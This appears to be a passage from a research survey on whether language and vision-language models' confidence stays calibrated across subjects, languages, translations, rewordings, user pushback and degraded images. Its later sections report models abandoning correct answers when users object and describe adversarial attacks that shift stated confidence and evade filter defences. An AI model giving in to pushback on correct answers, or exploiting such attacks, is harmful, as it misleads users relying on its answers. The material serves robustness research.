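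One study used CALM to train four models on general instructions, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and other subjects. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on all four: from 17.8% to 10.5% on Llama 3.1, from 5.8% to 3.8% on Vicuna, from 11.2% to 8.8% on OLMo 2 and from 33.5% to 8.2% on Mistral. Mistral's accuracy also fell, from 59.8% to 51.6%. Temperature scaling made calibration worse on Llama and Vicuna, but it did better than CALM on OLMo, with an ECE of 6.1%. In a second test, models trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA had an average calibration error of 6.7%, compared with 8.5% before training.

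The main results include accuracy and calibration error but not AUROC. They show that the method usually preserves accuracy, but not whether the model's confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Since the method is designed to push the model toward uncertainty, the simplest explanation for the results is that it lowers confidence on right and wrong answers alike. That would worsen calibration on any subject where the model was already underconfident.

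Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, found that fine-tuning on general knowledge, mathematics and trivia improved both calibration and discrimination in unseen fields, including medicine and law. But a model trained to give a numerical confidence for one question did not get better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly, and training on that choice did not improve the numerical confidence. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains.

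### Predictors that read the model's internal state

Lee and Lee's comparison included a separate predictor, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. This external estimator was trained on mathematics to judge the model's responses. Its AUROC fell from 0.72 on mathematics to 0.51 on the new subjects for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.83 to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B. Its ECE on the new subjects was 24% for both models, about half that of stated confidence after ordinary reinforcement learning. ECE alone would not have revealed that the estimator almost completely failed to transfer for Qwen2.5-7B.

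Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*. Their method, CoCal, trains a small network on the internal states a model produces while practising mathematics, including those from its early mistakes. One version is trained on whether each answer was right, and the other also on how often the model solved the question. Ni and colleagues then applied both to five sets of factual questions, on which Qwen3-8B's average accuracy was 31.1%.

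The second version had an average ECE of 10.4%, compared with 61.2% for the model's stated confidence. The first had an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.612. A similar network trained only on answers from the finished model had an ECE of 17.6% and an AUROC of 0.667, which suggests that training on the early mistakes helped.

CoCal's confidence also rose and fell with accuracy, which a general lowering of confidence would not achieve. The first version averaged 64% confidence and 64% accuracy on mathematics, 54% and 57% on WebQuestions, and 39% and 32% on SQuAD.

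However, untrained answer consistency was slightly better at ranking the factual answers. Ni and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured their agreement, which gave an AUROC of 0.739. The average confidence from this method was 62.8%, about twice the accuracy, and its ECE was 32.2%. As in Yax and colleagues' results, consistency was still useful for ranking answers on new subjects but did not give accurate probabilities. CoCal's confidence was closer to the actual accuracy, and it was much faster because a single answer took 0.37 seconds, while ten took 3.2.

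*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Kale trained one predictor of correctness on a model's internal state after it had answered, then trained a second to reproduce the first's estimates from the state before it answered. On factual questions, the second predictor had an AUROC of 0.731, compared with 0.696 for one trained directly on whether the answers were right. This advantage carried over to unseen datasets in the same field, though it was small for mathematics. Transfer between fields, such as from factual recall to mathematics, was substantially worse, and Kale concludes that these predictors generalise mainly within a field.

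Several differences could explain why CoCal transferred from mathematics to factual questions while Kale's predictor did not do well between fields. CoCal trained on many attempts at about 40,000 problems, whereas Kale's transfer tests within a field used at most 500 examples. CoCal also reads the model's internal state across the whole response, which may contain signs of hesitation that are similar in any subject. Before a long answer begins, the state may reveal little beyond the question's topic and apparent difficulty.

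## Controlled comparisons across languages

Moving a model from mathematics to trivia changes the subject and the difficulty at once. Asking it the same question in English and then in Swahili should change neither, at least for a fluent reader of both languages. If accuracy falls, the cause is either the model's weaker grasp of Swahili or the translation itself, and researchers can check whether confidence fell by the same amount. (This design measures the model's confidence, not how speakers of each language respond to confident wording.)

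In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned two multilingual models in English and tested their calibration in other languages. On XNLI, a multilingual set of inference questions, the model XLM-R had an ECE of 7.3% in English, 13.3% on average in the other languages and 19.1% in Swahili. ECE tended to be higher in languages with less pretraining text and in those whose grammar differed most from English. A temperature fitted on English data cut the average ECE outside English to 6.7%, compared with 5.4% when a separate temperature was fitted for each language. ECE alone doesn't show how much of the original increase outside English came from lower accuracy.

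### Confidence falls half as far as accuracy

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured the two changes separately. The study tested 25 open decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. Other software acts on these probabilities directly, for example to route a request or block a harmful message. The test had 1,880 English items and 23,746 matched items in 13 other languages, on tasks ranging from answering exam questions to detecting toxic text.

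In English, the models' average confidence was only 0.4 percentage points above their accuracy. Every model was less accurate in every other language. On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points but confidence fell by only 1.8, and overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

For each model, Du and colleagues also found the lowest confidence threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right. The last column of the table gives the accuracy of the answers that passed the same threshold in other languages.

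| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Growth in overconfidence | Accuracy at English threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | +2.0 | 91.3% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | +1.2 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 93.8% |
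| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | +1.6 | 92.6% |

The error rate among accepted answers was 10% in Tamil, double the 5% in English. The models accepted a smaller share of answers in Tamil (80%, compared with about 85% in English), but this reduction was too small to keep the error rate at the English level.

The loss of accuracy in Tamil depended largely on the pretrained model. The eight decision models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. Qwen3.8 already had this weakness before fine-tuning.

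Outside English, the base model Gemma 4 lost 2.8 points of accuracy while its confidence rose slightly, so its overconfidence grew by 3.0 points. Fine-tuning it on decision tasks in 13 languages reduced that growth to 1.1 points but left the accuracy loss almost unchanged. Other kinds of training can increase overconfidence. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning in languages with plentiful data raised confidence in low-resource languages, with little or no gain in accuracy.

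### The cost of a threshold for each language

The obvious fix is to set a new threshold for each language. When 50 labelled items in the language were used to set it, the accepted answers were 93.7% accurate on average across the 13 languages. Accuracy rose to 94.7% with 200 items and 94.9% with 500, almost exactly the target.

Restoring the accuracy lowers the answer rate to an average of 73% in the other languages and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Out of 1,000 Tamil questions, the English threshold would accept about 800 answers, 80 of them wrong. The Tamil threshold would accept about 600, 30 of them wrong, so it avoids 50 errors but also rejects 150 right answers. Part of the reason is that confidence separates right from wrong answers less well in Tamil, where AUROC was 0.853 compared with 0.895 on the same items in English, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

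Du and colleagues also tried temperature scaling. A temperature fitted on 500 items in each language reduced average ECE from 4.1% to 2.9%, but one fitted on only 50 items brought no improvement. Reusing the English temperature reduced average ECE only to 3.8%, but two models built on Qwen3.5 distort that average, because the English temperature raised their ECE from 4.8% to 13.6%. For the 13 models based on Gemma 4, it cut ECE from 4.0% to 3.0%, compared with 2.4% for temperatures fitted in each language.

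Labelled items can be inexpensive. *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang et al., 2026) found that a small set of cheaply translated examples improved calibration outside English. But cheap translations can make a model look safer than it is.

### How translation hides part of the gap

In Du and colleagues' test, accuracy on human translations was 4.1 points lower than in English, and overconfidence was 1.9 points higher. On items that a language model had translated for the study, accuracy was only 0.6 points lower and overconfidence did not grow. The two groups covered different tasks and languages, so the researchers also had all 25 models answer the same questions in English, in a human translation and in a language model's translation. The questions came from XNLI and from Belebele, a reading comprehension test.

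| Accuracy | English | Human translation | Language model's translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele, average of 13 languages | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| Belebele, Tamil | 98.8% | 83.5% | 92.6% |
| XNLI, average of 10 languages | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.2% |

The models scored higher on the language model's translations than on the human ones in all 23 combinations of test and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. Testing only on the language model's translations would have hidden about three quarters of the average accuracy loss on Belebele and three fifths of the loss on XNLI. It would also have hidden overconfidence, which on Belebele in Tamil was 3.9 points on the human translation and 0.6 on the language model's.

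Du and colleagues think a language model's translation probably stays close to the English original, which makes it easier for these models than text a person wrote. If so, a threshold fitted on such translations would be too lenient for people who write naturally in Tamil. Mistakes in the human translations could also lower accuracy, and the comparison doesn't rule this out. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) tested two models on school assessment questions in 43 languages and found a weaker effect in the same direction. Accuracy on machine translations was no lower than on the official human ones, and sometimes slightly higher.

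### Two studies that found little effect of language

In contrast, *Zuse* (Imam, 2026), which tested three decision models for European languages, found that calibration varied more across datasets than across languages. The models answered the same items from Belebele and SIB-200, a topic classification test, in 26 languages. For the largest model, the gap between confidence and accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across languages, about what sampling noise alone would produce. Across 11 datasets, the gap ranged from 7.1 points of underconfidence to 9.1 points of overconfidence. Knowledge questions produced overconfidence and grammar judgements produced underconfidence, so the best temperature for a dataset varied from about 0.25 to 2.5.

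Imam concludes that a new task needs its own calibration, while a new language on a known task needs less. (Imam founded the company that sells these models, and almost all the results come from single training runs.)

The languages and tasks explain the disagreement. In Du and colleagues' results, overconfidence grew by only 0.8 to 1.3 points in German, French, Spanish and Russian. Across all 13 languages, it grew by 1.7 points on Belebele and 0.1 on SIB-200. An effect of about 1 point would be hard to see in Imam's data, where the noise for each language is about 1.4 points. Imam also measured the spread among languages, which would barely change if overconfidence rose equally in every language except English. The choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement, since Imam's largest model uses Qwen3.8, the base model that did so badly in Tamil. The translation method doesn't explain it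 either, because people translated both Belebele and SIB-200.

Du and colleagues' data also support Imam's point about tasks. Overconfidence grew by 5.9 points on XNLI but hardly changed on reasoning tasks. The largest increases were for particular combinations of task and language, such as 8.4 points for knowledge questions in Tamil and 11.6 for safety judgements in Swahili. Imam's advice therefore seems reasonable for reading and topic tasks in well-supported European languages, but risky for Tamil. Imam's largest model averaged 85.1% accuracy on reading in languages that its base model officially supports and 60.5% in others. Calibration would be most likely to fail in the unsupported languages, but the paper reports only accuracy for them.

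The other apparent exception is *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Marathi, an Indian language. Kale translated 1,650 trivia, mathematics and logic questions with Google Translate, and asked the models to state their confidence before and after answering. Most changes in ECE were small. They ranged from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 5.1, with the largest rises for Claude on trivia.

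This study is too imprecise to contradict Du and colleagues. The 95% margins on the English ECE figures alone are between ±2 and ±6 points, so the study could easily miss an increase of 1.6 points. Machine translation may also have hidden some of the effect, although its influence is hard to predict. In Du and colleagues' data, items that earlier researchers had translated by machine showed larger losses than human translations.

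### Local knowledge

Kale's study is more informative about the difference between a new language and new subject matter. Three native speakers wrote 201 questions in Marathi about local events, using Marathi news reports published before the models' training cutoff. The table compares ECE on these questions with ECE on the trivia questions.

| Model and time of stated confidence | Trivia in English | Trivia in Marathi | Local questions in Marathi |
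|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before answering | 19.5% | 20.5% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4, after answering | 19.4% | 18.9% | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, before answering | 7.1% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, after answering | 7.7% | 12.2% | 25.5% |

Changing the language added at most 5 points, while changing from translated trivia to local questions added between 10 and 26. Discrimination was also poor. GPT-5.4's AUROC before it answered was 0.521, barely above chance. Each model did better after seeing its own answer, but ECE remained well above the level for trivia.

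As Kale acknowledges, the two Marathi sets differ in more than locality. People wrote one and a machine translated the other, and human graders gave partial credit only on the local questions. The local questions may also be harder. The results include ECE and AUROC but not accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from more wrong answers.

Asking the local questions in English as well would have helped separate the effect of language from that of knowledge. Two other studies made this comparison, though only for accuracy. *MultiNRC* (2025) reports that translating questions into English raised mathematics scores by 19.1 points for Spanish and 12.5 for Chinese, but made almost no difference on average for questions about culture. In *MultiLoKo* (2025), which covers local knowledge in 31 languages, models usually did better in the local language than in English. Tests translated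 from English will therefore miss the subjects where English isn't the easier language for a model.

### Better-calibrated layers inside the model

A language model processes text in layers and normally produces its probabilities only after the last one. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also computed probabilities from the earlier layers, using the same output step, and recorded the probability each layer gave to the model's final answer. They tested eight model families on human-translated questions in more than 100 languages.

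On a translated version of MMLU, LLaMA3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in 14 other languages. It was mostly underconfident outside English, the opposite of what Du and colleagues found in their decision models. Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. The ECE gap between English and the other languages varied widely by model. It was 18.5 points for LLaMA3, 5.5 for Qwen2.5, which was pretrained on 29 languages, and 1.6 for Qwen3, which was pretrained on 119. Olmo 3 was slightly better calibrated in the other languages than in English.

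Calibration improved all the way to the final layer in English, but in most other languages it was best a few layers earlier and then got worse. Earlier research suggests that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share, while the last layers prepare the output in a particular language. Zhou and colleagues think that training centred on English makes confidence estimates from the last layers worse for other languages.

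Their method, LACE, averages the layers that were better calibrated than the final one on a validation set in each language. It cut LLaMA3's ECE from 22.4% to 6.0% and Aya's from 24.4% to 11.4%. For LLaMA3, AUROC also rose from 0.64 to 0.73, so the earlier layers held better information about which answers were right. Aya's AUROC stayed at 0.68, which suggests that LACE mainly lowered the model's confidence.

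A single temperature for all languages did not help LLaMA3 and reduced Aya's ECE only to 15.4%. That comparison favours LACE because LACE uses labelled questions from every language. However, averaging one fixed set of layers for all languages reduced LLaMA3's ECE to 11.8%. On mathematics problems that LLaMA3 solved step by step, LACE reduced ECE from 38.4% to 19.3% outside English but raised it from 14.8% to 18.1% in English.

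Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, also found the most useful signals in the middle layers. They trained a simple predictor of correctness on a model's internal states for French answers and applied it to other languages. With Qwen3-8B on open-ended factual questions, the predictor's AUROC was 0.82 in French and Spanish but 0.73 in Polish, where a predictor trained on Polish reached 0.82. Discrimination was generally worse in languages less similar to French. Calibration did not follow this pattern, and the researchers attribute its changes mainly to the model's different accuracy in each language.

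Users cannot access the internal layers of most commercial models, but they can choose the language a model reasons in. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine ways of estimating uncertainty in 22 languages. When models reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates became about as good as those for high-resource languages. This suggests that the models understood the questions well enough and that the problem arose when they wrote out their reasoning in those languages.

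### Routing between small and large models

Differences in confidence between languages can also determine who gets the better model. To save money, a system may answer most questions with a small model and send the ones that model is least confident about to a larger one. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three pairs of models in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The study pooled the questions from all four languages and sent the larger model the half where the small model's top two options were closest in probability.

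This was more accurate than sending a random half of the questions to the larger model, by 1.4 to 4.7 points on Belebele and 2.5 to 5.6 on SIB-200. But the share of questions sent differed between languages by as much as 30 points. English usually had the smallest share, averaging 44%, compared with 53% for Bangla. Giving every language the same share raised accuracy in English by 1.35 points and lowered it in the other three by 0.3 to 0.6.

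Equal shares did not make the method work on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. Low confidence was barely better than chance at identifying errors that the larger model would correct, with an average AUROC of 0.510. Even among the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong.

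## Reworded, distracting and adversarial inputs

Within one language, people reword questions, make typing mistakes, mention misleading things and tell the model it is wrong. As with translation, none of this changes the right answer.

The results depend on how the input came to be altered. Most rewordings and typos are accidental and unrelated to the answer. A misleading addition pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, whether or not the user intends it. An adversary searches for inputs on which the model's confidence is wrong.

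### Harmless rewording and typos

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten confidence methods with 11 models on four sets of factual questions. They phrased the instructions around each question in ten ways, without changing the question itself, and measured how much confidence varied when the meaning of the answer stayed the same. On SciQ, the standard deviation averaged about 1 percentage point for stated confidence and 6 points for token probability.

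Stated confidence also stayed steady when it should have changed. The researchers sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence in answers with different meanings. Allowing for variation among equivalent answers, stated confidence differed by an average of only 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA, compared with 17 and 20 for token probability. A method that gives nearly the same number whatever the answer will easily pass a rewording test. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that a score based only on a question's difficulty, regardless of the answer, can have an ECE near zero and an AUROC of 0.83. Their robustness measure also excludes rewordings that changed the answer, which are the most likely to cause trouble.

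Rewording the content seems fairly harmless too, with exceptions. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary paraphrases barely changed a model's probability estimates, but that reordering the evidence did change them. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) finds that sampling answers across several paraphrases of a question improves calibration without reducing accuracy, and that an answer to a new paraphrase is more informative than another answer to the same one.

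Conformal prediction is more vulnerable to rewording because its guarantee requires source and target questions to be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) points out that the standard guarantee still holds if the same process rewords both sets. The guarantee no longer applies automatically if users reword their questions after the developer fixes the threshold.

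Typos do more damage, mostly to small models. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) tests decision models on inference questions with a 20% rate of character typos. A model with 0.8 billion parameters lost 10 points of accuracy, and 17% of its answers changed. Its ECE rose by only 3 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 9, so its confidence probably fell along with its accuracy. In models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, 5% to 8% of answers changed. At every size, typos mattered less than switching to HANS, a clean but unfamiliar test designed to catch models that judge by overlapping words.

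### Users who push back

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) studied a common misleading addition, a user's claim that the model's answer is wrong. Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 59.5% of 200 TriviaQA questions correctly. When the user objected without suggesting another answer, accuracy fell to 30%, as the model abandoned 71 right answers and corrected only 12 wrong ones. A plain statement of a plausible wrong answer reduced accuracy to 21.5%.

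In another version, the user objected and proposed a wrong answer, which reduced accuracy from 59% to 44% on the 195 questions with usable confidence scores. The table compares four confidence signals before and after this objection. The third signal is the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct, and the fourth comes from a predictor trained on the model's internal states for its first answers.

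| Confidence signal | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 49.7% | 37.5% | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Token probability | 23.0% | 41.1% | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Probability of "True" | 22.0% | 20.3% | 0.852 | 0.862 |
| Internal-state predictor | 11.8% | 26.0% | 0.848 | 0.649 |

The internal-state predictor was the best-calibrated signal before the objection, but its calibration error more than doubled afterwards. The ECE of stated confidence fell, but this is misleading because average stated confidence, 28% before the objection and 10% after it, was about 30 points below accuracy both times. Only the probability of "True" was about equally well calibrated before and after.

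These exact patterns come from one fairly small model. Phi-4's accuracy hardly changed under the same kind of objection (70% before and 71% after), and its stated confidence moved in the opposite direction from Qwen's. Across the models Tran examined, the signals consistently disagreed with one another, so results for one signal on single questions may not hold for another signal in a conversation.

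Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models accept a counterargument more readily when a user raises it as a reply than when the models see both positions side by side. Detailed reasoning made a counterargument more persuasive even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual feedback swayed the models more than formal criticism.

### Using distraction to correct confidence

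If a model gives up an answer easily, it may not have had good grounds for it. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, turn this idea into a correction. They ask each question once normally and then again with misleading additions, such as a claim that another option is correct. Instability is the share of distracted runs in which the answer changes, with each change weighted by the model's confidence in the new answer. The other ingredient is the gap between the original confidence and the average confidence under distraction. In simplified form,

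reliability = (1 − instability) ÷ gap in confidence

corrected confidence = original confidence ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (reliability − α)))

The method rescales reliability to a range from 0 to 10, and the researchers fit α and β on 200 labelled questions. In one example, α is 2, β is 1, and a model starts with 90% confidence. When distracted, it almost always changes its answer (instability of 0.95), and its confidence averages 95%. Reliability is 0.05 ÷ 0.05 = 1, and the corrected confidence is 24%. If the model instead mostly keeps its answer (instability of 0.1) but its confidence drops to 40%, reliability is 1.8 and the corrected confidence is 41%. The correction can only lower confidence, so it cannot fix underconfidence.

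The table gives average ECE before and after the correction, as a range across three kinds of distraction. Each average covers three to seven question sets, depending on the model and signal.

| Model | Token probability, before | Token probability, after | Stated confidence, before | Stated confidence, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 15.2% | 4.1–4.5% | 18.0% | 9.5–10.0% |
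| Qwen3, 8 billion | 26.3% | 3.8–5.2% | 14.8% | 6.3–8.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6% | 2.8–4.1% | 11.9% | 10.9–12.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 4.3–5.1% | 12.7% | 12.3–13.0% |

CaliDist's gains for token probability are large, but much of them comes from lowering confidence in general. Qwen3 gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%, so its raw Brier scores, which averaged 0.265, were close to its error rates. Replacing every confidence with the model's average accuracy on that question set would have given a Brier score of about 0.185. CaliDist did only slightly better, scoring between 0.176 and 0.181. It also added some information about individual answers, raising AUROC by 4 to 10 points on the four question sets with reported results. For the stated confidence of GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, the correction made almost no difference.

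Jawad and Caragea also reused α and β on new data. Values fitted on general inference questions improved calibration on scientific ones, and values fitted on commonsense questions improved it on algebra. Both transfers went from an easier set to a harder one. The recalibration experiments showed that transfer in this direction usually helps an overconfident model, so the result doesn't establish that the correction would also work from a harder set to an easier one.

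On ContractNLI, a test of reading legal contracts, CaliDist cut the ECE of Llama's stated confidence from 29.8% to 4.6%. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, it cut the ECE from 16.7% to 5.5%, but agreement among 15 sampled answers was the better overall measure there, with a Brier score of 0.078 compared with CaliDist's 0.141. All the open models in the study had fewer than 10 billion parameters. A larger model that resists distraction might keep its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones, which would give CaliDist little basis for distinguishing them.

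### Why calibration gives no protection against an adversary

A model that answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated at that confidence level. Someone who picks from these questions at random will get a wrong answer one time in ten. An adversary who knows which 100 answers are wrong can ask the same model only those questions, and will see 90% confidence and 0% accuracy.

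Adversarial selection of questions is an extreme case of covariate shift. Calibration constrains only the average accuracy on the original mix of questions, and an adversary can choose only those where the model is least accurate. Test designers who keep only the questions that models fail make a similar selection for a different purpose. The same argument applies to altered images.

Calibration in every subject separately would stop an adversary from gaining anything by choosing the subject, but not by choosing individual questions within it.

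Small average effects from harmless changes are weak evidence of safety. Suppose a random rewording turns a right answer into a wrong one 5% of the time and leaves confidence unchanged. An ordinary test, with one rewording per question, would show that accuracy fell by 5%. But if the effects of different rewordings are independent, someone who tries ten on each question will find an error on about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of the questions the model originally got right.

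### Attacks on stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for alterations that would lower stated confidence while keeping the meaning of the question similar. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 on 200 questions from each of MedMCQA, TruthfulQA and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning), and asked for confidence in four ways. They also ran a smaller test on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The table covers changes to the question's wording.

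| Models and alteration | Average fall in confidence | Questions where confidence fell | Right answers that changed | Wrong answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, synonyms | 5.8 points | 29% | 22% | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, wider changes | 7.6 points | 43% | 42% | 74% |
| Llama-3-70B, wider changes | 4.7 points | 33% | 27% | 62% |
| GPT-4o, wider changes | 4.8 points | 38% | 13% | 33% |

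The average falls are small because confidence did not change on most questions. Where it did fall, the first two models lost about 18 points on average. Confidence was easier to lower when it was already fairly low. Adding text to the model's general instructions had less predictable effects. It lowered average confidence by as much as 29.5 points in one setting on Llama-3-8B, but one version lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by only 1.6 points.

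Four defences against added text failed. Two altered the incoming text, one by paraphrasing it and the other by making small random changes. They did little to weaken the attacks, and they also changed confidence on prompts that had not been attacked. In one setting, paraphrasing raised Llama-3-8B's average confidence on such prompts by about 25 points. The other two defences were filters meant to block suspicious text, and in most cases they let more than half of the attacks through.

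These attacks tended to leave the models underconfident. That could make people ignore good answers or send too many of them for review, but confidence in a wrong answer is usually more dangerous. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They think such attacks are possible, but expect them to have less room to increase confidence because the models are already so confident.

An adversary can make a model overconfident without raising its confidence, by making its answers wrong while confidence stays high. Obadinma and Zhu's results suggest that this is feasible. On questions about whether a film review is positive, they used existing adversarial alterations designed to cause errors, not to influence confidence. These reduced accuracy effectively, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. In another test, they removed words from questions one at a time. The answers changed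 more and more often, but average confidence changed by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone.

There is also some evidence that confidence can rise without any improvement in accuracy. When Tran merely asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its average token probability rose by 14 points while its accuracy fell from 59.5% to 57%. Agreeing with the model's answer had almost the same effect. Tran also cites an earlier finding that token probability can increase when a model is persuaded to switch to a wrong answer. None of these experiments included a search for the inputs that raise confidence most, so they don't show how far an adversary could raise it.

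## Experiments with degraded, unfamiliar and missing images

Researchers can remove evidence by blurring, darkening or withholding an image, whereas rewording a question leaves its information intact. When evidence is removed, a well-calibrated model's confidence should fall as much as its accuracy.

Vision-language models handle both images and text. Some, such as CLIP, match images to labels. One part of the model turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each label, written as a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The more similar the two lists, the higher the label's score. The model converts the scores into probabilities, and the highest probability is its confidence. Others, such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL, write answers to questions about an image. Their confidence comes from the same signals as a language model's: token probability, stated confidence or answer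 consistency.

### Matching images to labels

In *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested 35 models, mostly CLIP and its relatives. They fitted a temperature on ordinary ImageNet photos and applied it to sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Before this correction, the models were not consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained on ImageNet. Afterwards, their average ECE fell to about 5%, while the ImageNet classifiers' average rose to about 15%.

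Even a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has a different set of only ten labels, reduced ECE on the renditions. About 40 to 50 images were enough to fit a temperature, although that left at least 950 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels without an example.

When no labelled photos were available, Tu and colleagues had GPT-3 describe each label and an image generator make images of it. A temperature fitted on these images cut average ECE on sketches from 17% to 7%. Before the correction, the average gap between a model's mean confidence and its accuracy was 16.5 points, almost the same as the ECE. Each model must therefore have been either mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident, which a single temperature can correct.

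These shifts may also have been milder for CLIP than for the ImageNet classifiers. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web images, which probably include many sketches and paintings.

Fine-tuning can undo some of this robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) includes a test of CoOp, a method that learns the wording around each label from a few examples. On ImageNet, CoOp raised CLIP's accuracy from 66.7% to 71.4% and lowered its ECE from 1.9% to 1.1%. On four shifted versions of ImageNet, average accuracy hardly changed, but average ECE rose from 4.8% to 7.2%. A developer who checked only ImageNet would have concluded that fine-tuning improved calibration. (The effect varied a great deal. ECE nearly doubled on ImageNet-A, a set of photos chosen to fool classifiers, but fell on the renditions.)

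Khan, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-calibrated covariate shift correction for few-shot classification in Vision-Language Models*, try to prevent this overconfidence during fine-tuning. Their method, CalShift, adds two penalties. One is meant to limit the effects of covariate shift and uses Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its parameters. The other penalises high confidence in wrong answers. They report that CalShift reduced ECE by 5.82% in the best case and improved accuracy by 3.5% on difficult shifted datasets. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) instead uses the original CLIP to correct the fine-tuned model's confidence on labels absent from the fine-tuning data.

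### Damaging images step by step

To test models that write answers, researchers usually take questions with known answers and degrade each image in stages, keeping the question the same. They then compare accuracy and confidence at each stage. Confidence should follow accuracy rather than image quality. If a model still recognises a blurred pizza, its confidence need not fall, and even when nothing in the image is visible, the model can still guess from the question.

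*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two models of about 2 billion parameters each on 100 photos of food, with four possible labels per photo. Ferdous damaged the photos in six ways, each at three strengths, to imitate the faults of phone photos. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen2-VL-2B.

| Damage | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
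|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Token probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did, until the photos became very dark. But the samples are small. Each of the first four rows includes only about 7 to 13 wrong answers, and the contrast on undamaged photos (0.92 against 0.49) depends on a single wrong answer.

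In severe darkness, accuracy fell by 77 points, to slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Stated confidence fell by 3 points, to 87%, and token probability fell by 6 points. The other model, SmolVLM, dropped from 97% to 42% accuracy in the dark, and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54. It rarely stated a confidence.

Token probability can be a poor guide to accuracy on undamaged images too. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images. Its token probability averaged 99.9%, but its accuracy was 55.6%. Every wrong answer would have passed a 90% confidence threshold. Very short answers may be part of the reason.

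In other experiments, confidence also responded too little to image damage. In *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026), confidence stayed stable as noise covered the part of the image that contained the answer. In *MedQ-Deg* (2026), every model became more overconfident as damage to medical images increased, and the weaker models were the most overconfident at severe levels. As in the fine-tuning experiments, nearly constant confidence would be enough to produce both patterns.

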